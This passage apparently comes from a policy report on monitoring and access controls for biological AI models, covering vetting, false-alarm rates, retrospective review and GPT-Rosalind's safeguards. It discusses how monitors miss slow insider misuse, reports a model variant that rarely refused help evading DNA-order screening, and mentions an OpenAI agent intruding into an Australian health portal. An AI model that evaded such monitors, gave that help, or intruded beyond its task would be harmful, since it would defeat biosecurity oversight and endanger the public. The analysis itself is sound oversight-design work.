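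In both examples, however, the review starts with a similarity flag. If the second user had generated a hazardous protein unlike anything in the databases, the software would not have flagged it, and nobody would have compared it with his declared project. The scheme therefore shares some of the weaknesses of the content screening that its designers criticize. Behavioral monitoring might still detect a change in how he used the model. An operator could also check every output against the declared project, but this would produce an alarm whenever a scientist tried something new.

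The examples also depend on users declaring a purpose that doesn't match their queries. If someone with a real vaccine project wanted to misuse the same viral sequences, there would be no mismatch to find. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that slow, careful misuse by a person with a genuine affiliation is hard to detect, and that no access system fully solves the problem of insiders. Bruce Ivins, the Army biodefense researcher whom the Justice Department blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, would have passed the institutional check easily.

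#### Penalties

The main penalty is loss of access. Operators would share lists of users and institutions they had excluded, so that someone banned from one platform couldn't simply move to another. An institution that repeatedly vouched for problematic users could lose access for all its researchers.

Feldman and colleagues expect this threat to make institutions vet people carefully. It could also make them reluctant to report problems they discover, since one bad user might count against hundreds of innocent colleagues. An operator could reduce that risk by being more lenient with institutions that report their own cases.

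Operators could adopt the whole scheme through their terms of service without waiting for a law. Federal agencies could later make such checks a condition of research grants, and the government could vet users of the riskiest models itself. But the scheme can't cover open-source models, and a government with a weapons program could set up a front institution to vouch for its own people. The paper leaves review deadlines, appeals and alarm thresholds to each operator. It reports no trial, so nobody knows how many scientists the scheme would flag or how many of those flags would be justified.

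### How useful bank alerts are

Feldman and colleagues consider banks' transaction monitoring an encouraging precedent because payment systems still handle enormous numbers of transactions despite it. They also point out that anti-money-laundering rules require only signals that people can investigate, not perfect detection. Banks have used these rules for decades, so there is some evidence on how often investigating the signals uncovers wrongdoing.

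Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks must send the government a *suspicious activity report* when they encounter possible crimes such as money laundering. They must also report large cash transactions, suspicious or not. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 banks about their alerts and reports in 2017.

| Stage | Number in 2017 | Share of previous stage |
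|---|---|---|
| Alerts the banks reviewed | About 16 million | |
| Suspicious activity reports they filed | Over 640,000 | 4% |
| Reports that led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement | About 26,000 | 4% |

The last number is an estimate that applies 4 percent, the median among banks that tracked inquiries, to all 19 banks. On that basis, about one alert in 600 led an investigator to contact the bank.

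The Bank Policy Institute represents banks, which pay for this monitoring and want the rules changed, so it has an interest in showing that the system is wasteful. The number of follow-up inquiries probably also understates the reports' usefulness, because investigators can search the reports in a government database without contacting the bank.

The survey's figures on sanctions lists are even lower. When banks compared payments and accounts with these lists, the median rate of true matches was 0.00004 percent, or four in ten million. "Know Your Scientist" relies on some of the same lists. The lists are a cheap way to exclude a few known people, but an operator shouldn't expect them to identify many dangerous users.

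#### Alerts that start cases and records that support them

Critics and defenders of bank monitoring cite very different figures. In fiscal year 2025, only 11.7 percent of criminal investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, began with a suspicious activity report, according to *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026). Anthony writes for the Cato Institute, a think tank, and wants to end the Bank Secrecy Act.

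His headline makes the system look worse than his own data do. He estimates that the IRS opened 2,631 investigations, and 11.7 percent of that is about 308, which is more than the 275 he attributes to all bank reports. He also compares one agency's investigations with reports that many agencies use, and most of those reports concern cash transactions that nobody considered suspicious.

According to government figures cited by ABA Banking Journal, more than 87 percent of the criminal investigations that the IRS recommended for prosecution over two years had a related bank filing. At the FBI, 16 to 40 percent of investigations were linked to such filings in fiscal year 2024, depending on the type of crime. *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations* (Bramwell, 2026) describes similarly heavy use by the IRS in 2025.

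These figures are compatible because a bank report seldom starts an investigation, but investigators who already have a suspect often find a report about that person or company. Anthony makes the same distinction and concludes that investigators should get a warrant for the records they need. For biological models, the bank evidence supports keeping logs for later investigations more than it supports relying on them for early warning.

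#### Where banks and biological models differ

Banks have far more real crime to learn from than operators of biological models do, but they still get little feedback on the reports they file. The Government Accountability Office's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful these reports are, so the government can't tell banks which ones helped. The operator of a biological model would have even less to learn from, and might dismiss a thousand alarms without ever finding out whether any of them were real.

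Some differences from banking make monitoring more promising in biology. A specialist model might have thousands of users, compared with a bank's millions of customers, and a reviewer who understands protein design could get to know the main research groups. The possible harm is also much larger, so one useful alert in 600 may justify the work of review when the aim is to prevent a deadly outbreak, even if that rate is too low for fighting tax evasion. This depends on reviewers still reading the 600th alert properly.

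### False alarms when misuse is rare

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when nearly all users are innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that a model handles one million sessions, of which five are malicious, and that software flags 90 percent of the malicious sessions and 1 percent of the legitimate ones. If a second check clears 95 percent of the false alarms and keeps 80 percent of the true ones, about 500 false alarms remain, along with about four malicious sessions.

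| | Malicious sessions | Legitimate sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5 | 999,995 |
| Flagged by the software | 4.5 | About 10,000 |
| Still flagged after the second check | 3.6 | About 500 |

After the first check, about one flagged session in 2,200 is malicious. The second check raises this to about one in 140, but it also discards an average of 0.9 true alarms. Together, the two checks find 72 percent of the malicious sessions.

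The share of flagged sessions that are malicious follows from a short formula:

share = m × d / (m × d + (1 − m) × f)

Here m is the malicious share of all sessions, d is the share of malicious sessions that the software flags, and f is the share of legitimate sessions that it flags. When m is tiny, improving d does little to help the reviewers. Even if the software caught all five malicious sessions, it would still raise about 10,000 false alarms. For one flag in ten to be correct without a second check, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one legitimate session in 25,000.

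#### Why test scores can mislead

The same detector can look excellent in a test. Wittmann and colleagues scored screening software with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and TN are the numbers of hazardous and harmless items that the software classified correctly. FP is the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed hazards. The score is 1 if every answer is right, −1 if every answer is wrong, and about 0 if the software does no better than chance. On pieces of DNA 50 nucleotides long, the tools scored between about 0.5 and 0.8.

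The test set contained 5,505 hazardous sequences and 1,036 harmless ones, so more than five in six were hazardous. On that mixture, the hypothetical detector with a 90 percent detection rate and a 1 percent false-alarm rate would score about 0.76. On the million sessions, it would score about 0.02. Its detection and false-alarm rates are the same in both cases, but the million sessions include far more innocent ones that it could flag by mistake. Before buying a detector, an operator should therefore ask what its false-alarm rate is on ordinary research and how many alarms per month that would mean for the operator's own users.

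#### What the second check needs

The example assumes that the second check removes 95 percent of false alarms, which is optimistic unless that check uses different information from the first. If the software flags a vaccine researcher because her sequences resemble influenza proteins, another similarity search will probably flag her again. Checking her declared project or calling her institution is more likely to show whether her work is legitimate. Combining signals helps most when legitimate users who trigger one rarely trigger the others.

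Many of the 500 false alarms would probably come from a few laboratories that work on pathogens. An operator could save its reviewers a lot of time, and the scientists a lot of irritation, by approving a laboratory's project once and ignoring the flags that the project explains. But the operator would then give the least scrutiny to the people with the skill and materials to do the most harm. As a compromise, it could approve a narrow set of sequences for each project and keep flagging everything outside that set.

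#### A smaller model

Restricting access reduces the review workload. Suppose a high-risk design model is open only to verified users and handles 20,000 sessions a year. The same detector would flag about 200 sessions, and the same second check would leave about ten for a reviewer to investigate in depth. Even a small operator could probably handle ten cases a year, whereas 500 would need a dedicated team.

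If the malicious share of sessions stayed at five in a million, however, the model would receive one malicious session every ten years on average. Because the two checks miss some of these, a reviewer would wait about 14 years for a genuine alarm. Verifying users would probably lengthen that wait. Over those 14 years, the reviewer would have closed around 140 false alarms and might well close the real one out of habit. The operator could guard against this by occasionally adding invented suspicious sessions to the queue and checking whether the reviewer catches them.

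## Reviewing use afterwards instead of refusing requests

*Retrospective review* means examining logged use after the model has delivered its output. An operator that wants to act sooner can use *real-time blocking*, in which software automatically stops a request or an output while the user waits. Both can rely on the same detection software. Suppose it flags a vaccine researcher because her sequences look too much like influenza. With real-time blocking, she gets a refusal and has to appeal or do without. If the operator reviews use afterwards instead, she gets her sequences, and somebody may read the session the next day and close the case without her hearing about it.

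Operators whose customers have good reasons to work on dangerous material have reason to prefer reviewing use afterwards to refusing requests. An operator that can see how people use its model may refuse fewer requests, or check people less strictly before giving them access, because it expects to catch misuse later. But it accepts that a malicious user will sometimes get an answer.

Reviewing use afterwards also gives hostile users less information, because a refusal reveals immediately that something in the request set off the filter, while a review reveals nothing until the operator acts.

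As a middle course, an operator can hold a flagged output until a person has reviewed it, as Feldman and colleagues suggest in "Know Your Scientist". The scientist then waits a few hours for the answer instead of being refused. This is practical only if flags are rare. The small design model in the earlier example raised about 200 flags a year, or four a week, and one reviewer could probably check those the day they came in. Holding outputs is awkward for software agents, however. If Ana Lindqvist left an agent running overnight, it would stop at the first flag until the reviewer arrived in the morning.

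### Looser checks for hosted models

Carter and Butchello's managed access framework allows lighter user checks when an operator hosts a model and monitors what people do with it. For any model above the lowest risk level, the operator may then check users as if the model were one level less risky.

The oversight they suggest ranges from very light to severe:

- count each user's queries, look at the pattern, and verify heavy users further;
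- screen requests for anything that raises biosecurity concerns or falls outside the tool's normal use, such as a request to a general-purpose tool for designs related to a high-risk pathogen;
- run AI agents that look for less obvious patterns of use;
- contact the user, or refuse to generate the output;
- involve law enforcement when warranted, an idea that a few participants in the project raised.

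Carter and Butchello let the operator decide how much oversight to apply, since the right amount depends on the tool, its risk level, the context and the number of users. They also want operators to monitor any training that customers do on a hosted model with their own data, because it could introduce new risks. But they concede that many monitoring methods are underdeveloped and need investment. An operator that relaxed its checks today because it monitors use might therefore be relying on methods that don't work very well yet.

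The discount also fits risk levels 3 and 4 better than level 2, because retrospective review requires somebody to follow up with. At level 2, hosted users need no identity check, so a reviewer who finds a worrying session has no institution to call, and a banned user can probably return under another email address. Refusing the request is almost the only measure that would work. At levels 3 and 4, the operator at least knows the user's affiliation and can ask about the session. The weakness at level 2 may not matter much in practice, because level 2 models by definition have little capability that a malicious user would want.

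Fairness is a separate argument for reviewing use afterwards instead of refusing requests. Carter and Butchello interviewed 15 people about an early draft of the framework, and several worried that measures of legitimacy favor well-funded, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. A scientist at a two-year-old institute may struggle to prove that she belongs to the research community, yet use a model responsibly. An operator that can monitor her use has less need to judge her by her employer.

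Several companies, including Neurosnap, Tamarind Bio and Benchling, already host biological tools for commercial reasons. Carter and Butchello think these platforms' access practices may meet some biosecurity needs, although they were not designed for that purpose. A platform that bills by use must already record which account ran which tool, and how often. Those records would be enough to count queries, but more demanding kinds of oversight require the content of the queries.

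### GPT-Rosalind

OpenAI has gone further than this with GPT-Rosalind, a family of language models for life sciences research. It introduced the first model on 16 April 2026, with Amgen, Moderna and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the customers, according to the news site Infobae. At first, only organizations in the United States could apply. They had to conduct legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper governance and controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, published in late May, extended access to vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefense and public health. The company opened the program to eligible organizations worldwide in September.

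The clearest example of the bargain is GPT-Rosalind-5.5, from June 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company trained its general model GPT-5.5 further on life sciences data and taught it not to refuse sophisticated biology queries. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. But it doesn't have the automated monitors that OpenAI runs on its widely available flagship models, which can block unsafe outputs in real time. OpenAI instead describes trusted access as the "primary safeguard" for GPT-Rosalind-5.5.

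#### Who gets access

OpenAI vets organizations more than individuals. It looks at an applicant's mission, intended use, governance and ability to control who uses the model. If the applicant is not a government body, OpenAI also verifies the business and runs compliance checks. The approved organization then chooses its own users. It must limit access to people with a legitimate need, end their access when the need ends, and have controls against misuse by insiders. In Lindqvist's case, OpenAI would vet Northmere University and the university would vet her, much as in "Know Your Scientist".

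OpenAI's help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* prohibits customers from sharing passwords or building GPT-Rosalind into a product for outsiders. Review depends heavily on this rule because, without it, thousands of outsiders could reach the model through one approved company, and all their requests might appear in OpenAI's records under that company's name.

American university laboratories can apply through a separate academic plan, under which the principal investigator or a designated lab lead controls access. In a small laboratory, that person could easily be the model's heaviest user.

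#### What OpenAI looks for afterwards

After granting access, OpenAI looks for signs of biological weaponization, hacking, unauthorized access, and use that doesn't fit the customer's approved purpose. Its automated classifiers alert somebody instead of stopping the output. OpenAI also uses account-level and organization-level indicators, information from the customer and, "where available", specialist review of activity that may be high-risk.

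OpenAI also tries to notice changes in how the customer operates, such as lapsed access controls, an unresolved security concern or a new group of users. It can then ask for information, monitor more closely, narrow access, require the customer to fix a problem, or revoke access.

How much a reviewer can see varies by customer. OpenAI says its review process depends on how the customer has deployed the model and what information OpenAI has. Approval for GPT-Rosalind does not by itself turn on zero data retention, under which OpenAI would not store prompts and outputs. A customer that obtained zero data retention separately would presumably leave OpenAI much less to review.

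Even an ordinary customer's records may omit much of the science. OpenAI advises researchers with large datasets to keep the files in their own storage and let the model run specific analyses on them. A log of inputs and outputs would contain the question, the model's steps and the results it read, but not the rest of the dataset. If the dataset were hazardous, a reviewer might have to infer that from the file names and the questions.

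#### Why the lower tier has stricter monitoring

OpenAI now divides approved organizations into two tiers. The lower tier, Discovery, is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data, writing code and planning experiments. The higher tier, Research, is for what OpenAI calls "frontier biological work", and only this tier includes version 6, the newest model. Discovery customers need another review and approval to move up.

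Discovery customers use version 5.5 with a separate set of safeguards. OpenAI monitors them more strictly than Research customers, even though Research customers have the more capable model. OpenAI's help page does not explain why, but two reasons are plausible. OpenAI probably vets Discovery customers less closely before admitting them, so it watches them more closely afterwards. This would match Carter and Butchello's framework, where monitoring makes up for lighter vetting. Strict monitoring may also be less disruptive for Discovery customers, because someone who mostly summarizes papers will rarely set off a sensitive alarm, while a virology laboratory might do so often.

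OpenAI relies most on vetting where a mistake would be most serious. Its checks on an organization can expose a fake company, but they reveal little about a dishonest scientist at a real one. Such a scientist at a Research customer would have the best model and the less strict monitoring, so the employer's insider controls would be the main protection.

#### Version 6 and its refusal rates

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October 2026, together with the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). According to Infobae's account of the addendum, the model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general flagship model, with no added training data or further tuning. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it.

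The two have the same weights, so comparing them shows fairly directly what a looser limit does. OpenAI tested both on multiple-choice questions about biological risk that it wrote with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The questions cover every stage of creating a biological threat and focus on practical knowledge that is hard to find in writing. OpenAI also reported the refusal rate of version 5.5.

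| Model | Who can use it | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | General users | 29.2% |
| GPT-Rosalind-6 | Approved organizations | 9.4% |
| GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Approved organizations | 1.8% |

The refusals made a large difference to the scores. When OpenAI took each model's most common answer from 32 attempts and gave no credit for refusing, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3 percent right and GPT-6 Astra got 63.3 percent. The two are copies of the same model and should know the same things, so the 15-point gap is probably a rough measure of how much knowledge OpenAI gives to approved scientists but withholds from the public.

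OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to estimate ability that safety training may hide. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0 percent on this measure. OpenAI uses 80 percent as an indication of "High" biological capability, the level below "Critical" in its risk framework.

Version 6 refused about five times as often as version 5.5, so OpenAI has moved part of the way back towards refusing. OpenAI may have become more cautious because the model had improved. On the company's own tests, the success rate rose from 16.7 to 37.7 percent in genomic data analysis and from 28.9 to 49.6 percent in medicinal chemistry. The change may also have been less deliberate, since OpenAI had specifically trained version 5.5 not to refuse difficult biology questions but didn't do this for version 6.

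The refusal rates don't show whether version 6, like version 5.5, runs without real-time blocking. A model can refuse often with no blocking software, or rarely with a strict filter that checks every output.

With version 6, customers must also have a qualified person check the model's results before using them in experiments, publications or important decisions, according to Infobae. The main purpose is presumably to catch scientific errors. But if the checker is not the user, a colleague also sees the design before it reaches the laboratory, and that colleague will know far more about the project than a reviewer at OpenAI. A scientist acting alone could skip the check.

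OpenAI also treats version 6 as Critical in cybersecurity, as it does GPT-6 Astra. Reviewers of a biology service therefore have to look for hacking too. This may be easier than reviewing biological requests, because work on a vaccine can be a legitimate reason to ask about influenza proteins but is rarely a reason to attack somebody's network.

### When review comes too late

Once the model has delivered an output, the operator can't take it back. Closing the account stops only what the user would have asked next. So the value of review depends on how many sessions a harmful project needs and how quickly the operator acts. In a simple model, the chance that a malicious user finishes the project is

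(1 − p)^(n − k)

Here n is the number of sessions the project needs, and p is the chance that the operator recognizes any one of them as dangerous. The delay, k, is the number of sessions the user completes before the account closes, counting the one that raised the alarm. If k is as large as n, the user always finishes. Real-time blocking corresponds to k = 0, provided that the operator also closes the account. With p at 10 percent, the chance of finishing is:

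| Project | Blocking (k = 0) | Fast review (k = 5) | Slow review (k = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 sessions | 1.5% | 2.5% | 12% |
| 3 sessions | 73% | 100% | 100% |

For the long project, fast review is nearly as effective as blocking, and the operator doesn't have to refuse anyone. For the short one, review is useless and blocking isn't very effective either. The numbers overstate the operator's success in both cases, because they are calculated as if each session were an independent chance to notice the danger. Software that fails to recognize the danger in one session will probably miss it in the next.

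A novice who needs help at every step resembles the first row, and an expert who wants one design resembles the second. Reviewing use afterwards is also easier to defend for a model that mainly gives advice than for a strong sequence designer. People tend to seek laboratory advice over many exchanges, as one attempt after another fails, but they can download a design file in a minute.

By OpenAI's own tests, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was much better at advice. One test used 52 laboratory procedures written by scientists with doctorates, each with three questions about realistic mistakes. The model answered 53.3 percent correctly, against 44.1 percent for the general GPT-5.5. It did far worse at design:

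- Given five similar proteins, only one of which really attached to its target, it succeeded on 3.13 percent of problems within four attempts. OpenAI proposes 50 percent as the level at which to worry.
- When it designed DNA to attract particular proteins that switch genes on and off, it beat a simple, freely available method 13.64 percent of the time. OpenAI had set 80 percent as the threshold for significant ability.

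These results make it less likely that a single answer from version 5.5 would give an attacker a working design, which partly justifies delivering answers before reviewing them. They would not justify doing so for a specialist design model or a language model that operates one.

There is even less time for review when a model can send designs straight to a laboratory robot, because the robot may produce a physical sample before anyone opens the log. Carter and Butchello wrote their criteria for computer-only tools, and suggest that tools connected to laboratory robots may need additional oversight. Holding flagged outputs for review seems like the minimum safeguard for such tools.

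The tolerable delay also depends on how much legitimate work real-time blocking would disrupt. For the small design model in the previous section, blocking would interrupt about 2,000 legitimate sessions over ten years to stop, on average, slightly less than one malicious session. If each interruption set a scientist back one working day, the total would be about eight years of one person's work. That loss would be well worth accepting if the output could have led to an epidemic, but not if the design would have failed in the laboratory anyway. People who disagree about blocking often agree about the number of false alarms but disagree about how likely a delivered output is to cause harm.

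### What happens when the model's own refusals fail

An operator that doesn't block requests in real time still has the model's trained refusals, but these can weaken from one version to the next without the developer noticing. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, describes such a case. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, SecureBio tested several variants that shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards.

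One set of test requests was for help evading the screening of DNA orders. An early variant rarely refused them when OpenAI's external biology classifiers were switched off. Earlier models that SecureBio had tested in the same way, such as GPT-6 Astra, had not behaved like this. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the set. The variants with the full safeguards intended for the public had refused the task throughout.

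The full safeguards stopped requests that the early variant would have answered, so the public would have had some protection even if nobody had found the fault. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has no real-time blocking of this kind. If its own refusals failed in a similar way, approved users would get the answers, and OpenAI would depend on a reviewer to notice. SecureBio's finding concerns a different model and one type of request, so it doesn't show that GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has the same fault. But it does suggest keeping a narrow blocker for the few requests that almost no legitimate scientist would make, and leaving everything else to review. Such a blocker should cause few false alarms.

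### Testing whether review works

An outside team can test refusals within days by sending a model a set of requests and counting the answers. Retrospective review is harder to test because the tester has to wait to see whether anybody reacts. In its system card for version 5.5, OpenAI describes the signals it uses and the penalties it can impose. It does not state how many sessions the classifiers flag, how many a specialist reads, how long that takes or how often OpenAI has revoked access. Without such figures, an outsider can't tell whether the review compensates for the missing blocker.

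The number of revocations alone would reveal little, because zero revocations could mean either that all of OpenAI's customers were honest or that its reviewers had missed the dishonest ones. The time between a flag and a decision would be more informative, because it determines k. The best evidence would come from a test in which outside evaluators, with OpenAI's consent, used approved accounts to run invented suspicious sessions at unannounced times. The share of sessions that reviewers found would estimate p, and the dates would show the delay.

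OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover from its own records that its agent had intruded into the Australian health portal. The case did not involve a customer, but it is a discouraging example of how long review can take. A user who ran one session each working day would complete 40 sessions in that time, enough to finish the longer project in the table.

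## Researchers' confidentiality and commercial secrecy

The records that OpenAI searched after the Australian intrusion came from its own training and evaluation runs, so customer confidentiality presumably did little to restrict the search. A log of what customers do with a biological model is harder to search freely, because it contains scientists' unpublished ideas and companies' trade secrets. Both groups have reasons to object to logging even if they would never misuse a model. Scientists mainly fear being judged by their questions, while companies fear that competitors could use the answers.

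### What a scientist's queries reveal

A scientist's papers mostly contain the ideas that worked, but her query log also contains the ones that failed and the ones she hasn't started on yet. A rival who learned that she had spent three months on a lipase from a hot-spring microbe and then dropped it could avoid spending the same time on it, or, if she was still working on it, could try to publish first.

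Researchers' questions about dangerous pathogens can also be misread. A virologist has ordinary reasons to ask how a virus gets into lung cells, or why one strain is deadlier than another, but someone who read fifty such questions in a row without knowing her work might suspect her of planning harm. If that prospect keeps her from asking, lawyers call it a *chilling effect*, which means that people avoid something lawful because they fear what will happen if somebody notices.

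The deterrence formula from earlier suggests that lawful questions are easier to deter than misuse, because most single questions are worth little to the person asking. Suppose a microbiologist values the answer to a passing question at 1. If she sees a 0.2 percent chance that it leads to a false accusation, and puts the harm to her career at 1,000, her expected penalty is 2, so she doesn't ask. A determined insider who valued the result at 500 would go ahead despite an expected penalty of 90.

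The same goes for warnings. An email like those in the hospital trial might deter an innocent virologist from asking the model more questions if she read it as an accusation.

### Wikipedia readers after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents revealed that the agency monitored internet traffic on a huge scale. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, tested whether people then read less about terrorism on Wikipedia. He found 48 English articles that matched terrorism-related words on a list the Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. He added up their monthly page views from January 2012 to August 2014, which came to more than 81 million.

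One of the 48 articles was "Biological weapon". Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be, on a scale from 1 to 5, to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring people online. Biological weapons scored 3.18, compared with an average of 2.62 across all topics. Pirates scored 2.10 and improvised explosive devices 3.46.

Average monthly views of the 48 articles were about 19 percent lower after June 2013 than before. This simple comparison ignores any trend that was already under way, so Penney also fitted a model equivalent to this one:

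views = a + b × m + c × after + d × s

Here m is the number of months since the start of the study, *after* is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on, and s is the number of months since the disclosures. The starting level is a, the original monthly trend is b, the sudden change is c, and the change in the trend is d. In one version, Penney left out the article on Hamas because its readership had increased sharply in two of the months due to fighting in Gaza. For the other 47 articles, b was 41,421, c was −693,617 and d was −67,513. Readership had been growing by about 41,000 views a month, fell at once by almost 700,000, and then shrank by about 26,000 a month.

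He ran the same model on several other groups of articles:

| Articles | Sudden drop in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| All 48 on terrorism | Over 30% |
| The same without Hamas | Just under 25% |
| The 30 that raters found most sensitive, minus outliers | 26% |
| 23 on domestic security agencies and related topics | 19% |
| 34 on infrastructure, such as bridges and airports | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% |

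English Wikipedia as a whole lost 15 percent of its views that month, which accounts for more than half of the drop in the terrorism articles. Penney subtracts this overall decline and is left with a drop of about 10 percentage points, twice the 5 percent fall that Marthews and Tucker had earlier found in Google searches for sensitive terms.

The comparison with the domestic security articles is weaker than Penney suggests. He describes their 19 percent drop as statistically insignificant, but his results table gives it a p-value of 0.010, which most researchers would call significant. The drop shrinks to 7 percent and becomes insignificant only after he corrects for autocorrelation, the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the previous one. The terrorism articles still fell by 25 percent after that correction, so the gap between the groups is about 18 points, compared with about seven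 points without the correction.

Penney lists other limits. He had no true control group, since the surveillance potentially affected everyone. He counted page views rather than people, and couldn't tell which countries the readers were in or whether they read the same material elsewhere. His data end in August 2014, so they can't show whether the effect lasted. The Boston Marathon bombing, two months before the disclosures, probably raised interest in terrorism that spring, and some of the later decline could be that interest fading.

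Penney's Wikipedia study supports a chilling effect of moderate size, but it can't establish how large the effect would be among biologists. They might react more strongly than Wikipedia readers, who don't have to log in, because a verified user's name and employer are recorded with every question. They might also react less, because they need the answers for their work and many are used to security checks. An operator could measure the effect by copying Penney's design and comparing the number of queries on sensitive but legitimate topics before and after it announced logging. Queries on innocuous topics, such as laundry enzymes, would be the comparison group.

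American courts have given little help to people who censor themselves for fear of surveillance. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), as Penney recounts, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance and called such fears too speculative.

An operator can ease researchers' fears about confidentiality while still keeping a log. It could tell users what triggers a review, let staff open only sessions that software has flagged, and delete the content of all other sessions after a few months. Each measure would make investigations harder. Reviewers would not see anything the software missed, and early deletion would remove the kind of long history that made Bruce Ivins's evenings in the laboratory look unusual. These promises would also bind only the operator and its staff, and other people may have a legal right to the log.

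### Who could obtain a log

#### Employers, police and the public

An employer often has the easiest access to a researcher's logs, because the university or company is the operator's customer and its administrators manage the accounts. Whether they can also read the sessions depends on the product and the contract. In a laboratory on OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind, the person who manages access may be a postdoctoral researcher's supervisor. A postdoc who doubts the supervisor's best-known result, or plans to start a company, may worry more about the supervisor reading her queries than about a stranger at OpenAI reading them.

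American police generally need a warrant to make an online provider hand over the content of messages, but a subpoena is often enough for account details such as a name and address. How far these rules extend to conversations with an AI model is less settled. The operator may also report something alarming to the police without being asked.

The public can request query logs from state universities, which are subject to their states' public-records laws. Many of these laws exempt unpublished research, but the exemptions differ. In 2014, the Supreme Court of Virginia let the University of Virginia withhold a climate scientist's emails under that state's exemption. A request usually wouldn't cover a log on the operator's computers, but it might cover a copy on the university's servers.

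Records requests have also improved biosafety. In 2007, a request by the Sunshine Project, a group that monitored biological weapons research, revealed that Texas A&M University had failed to report a laboratory worker's infection with *Brucella*, then a select agent. The request would have failed under a rule that kept all records of work with dangerous pathogens secret.

#### *The New York Times* v. OpenAI

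People suing the operator can also obtain logs, even if the lawsuit has nothing to do with the users. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023, claiming that the company had infringed its copyright by training models on its articles. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations indefinitely, even those that users had deleted, according to the law firm Duane Morris' blog post *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025).

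The order covered OpenAI's Free, Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions and API customers without a zero data retention agreement, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions, according to OpenAI's answers to users, which the software developer Willison quoted on his blog. The obligation ended on 26 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), though The New York Times still wanted the company to keep some data from April to September of that year.

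The plaintiffs also wanted to read the conversations. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* puts the newspaper's first demand at 1.4 billion chats, while The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* (2025) puts it at 120 million. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million, then tried to hand over only the chats in which a search found the plaintiffs' work. It argued that 99.99 percent of the transcripts had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant chats.

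Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, because even unrelated chats could bear on its defense that it had made fair use of the articles. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her on 5 January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reported. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that Wang considered sufficient:

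- the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million;
- the removal of identifying details;
- a protective order that limits what the parties may do with the material.

Stein also distinguished the chats from wiretapped phone calls. *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*, a summary by the law firm Pearl Cohen, quotes the ruling that users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to OpenAI. A scientist who types an unpublished idea into a hosted model also voluntarily discloses it to the model's provider.

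In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI confirms in its chronology that it complied with the order for 20 million logs, under controls meant to stop the newspaper from copying irrelevant chats. As of late November, the chronology did not include the order for 88 million.

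Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the people who wrote the chats, and doubted that removing names would protect them. That doubt is well founded in biology. If OpenAI removed Lindqvist's name from her session, the 271-letter sequence of her lipase would remain, and anyone who knew which laboratory worked on that enzyme could identify her. Masking the sequence too would protect her but leave very little to review.

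The privacy lecturer Ryan Kriger blamed the company for the risk, arguing in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025) that a firm that cared about privacy would not collect so much data or keep it longer than it needed. An operator that keeps logs for biosecurity can answer that it does need them, but it can't control who else obtains them through a court order. The longer it stores logs, the more records become available to both investigators and plaintiffs.

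OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind is built on its Business subscription, the successor to Team. If a court repeated the 2025 order with the same scope, OpenAI would presumably have to preserve the chats of university laboratories on that plan, but not those of drug companies with Enterprise agreements.

#### The protection that select agent records have

Under 42 U.S.C. 262a(h), a provision of the 2002 bioterrorism law, the federal agencies concerned may not release registration and transfer records under the Freedom of Information Act if those records would show which laboratory holds which agent. They must also withhold a laboratory's site-specific security measures and its reports of thefts, losses and releases. Inspection reports have weaker protection. The agency may withhold identifying details from them if it decides that publishing those details would endanger public health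 or safety.

None of this would protect a query log. The provision covers only information about physical agents held by federal agencies, and protects it against only one kind of request. It doesn't prevent a plaintiff in a civil case from obtaining records or determine what a state university must release under state law.

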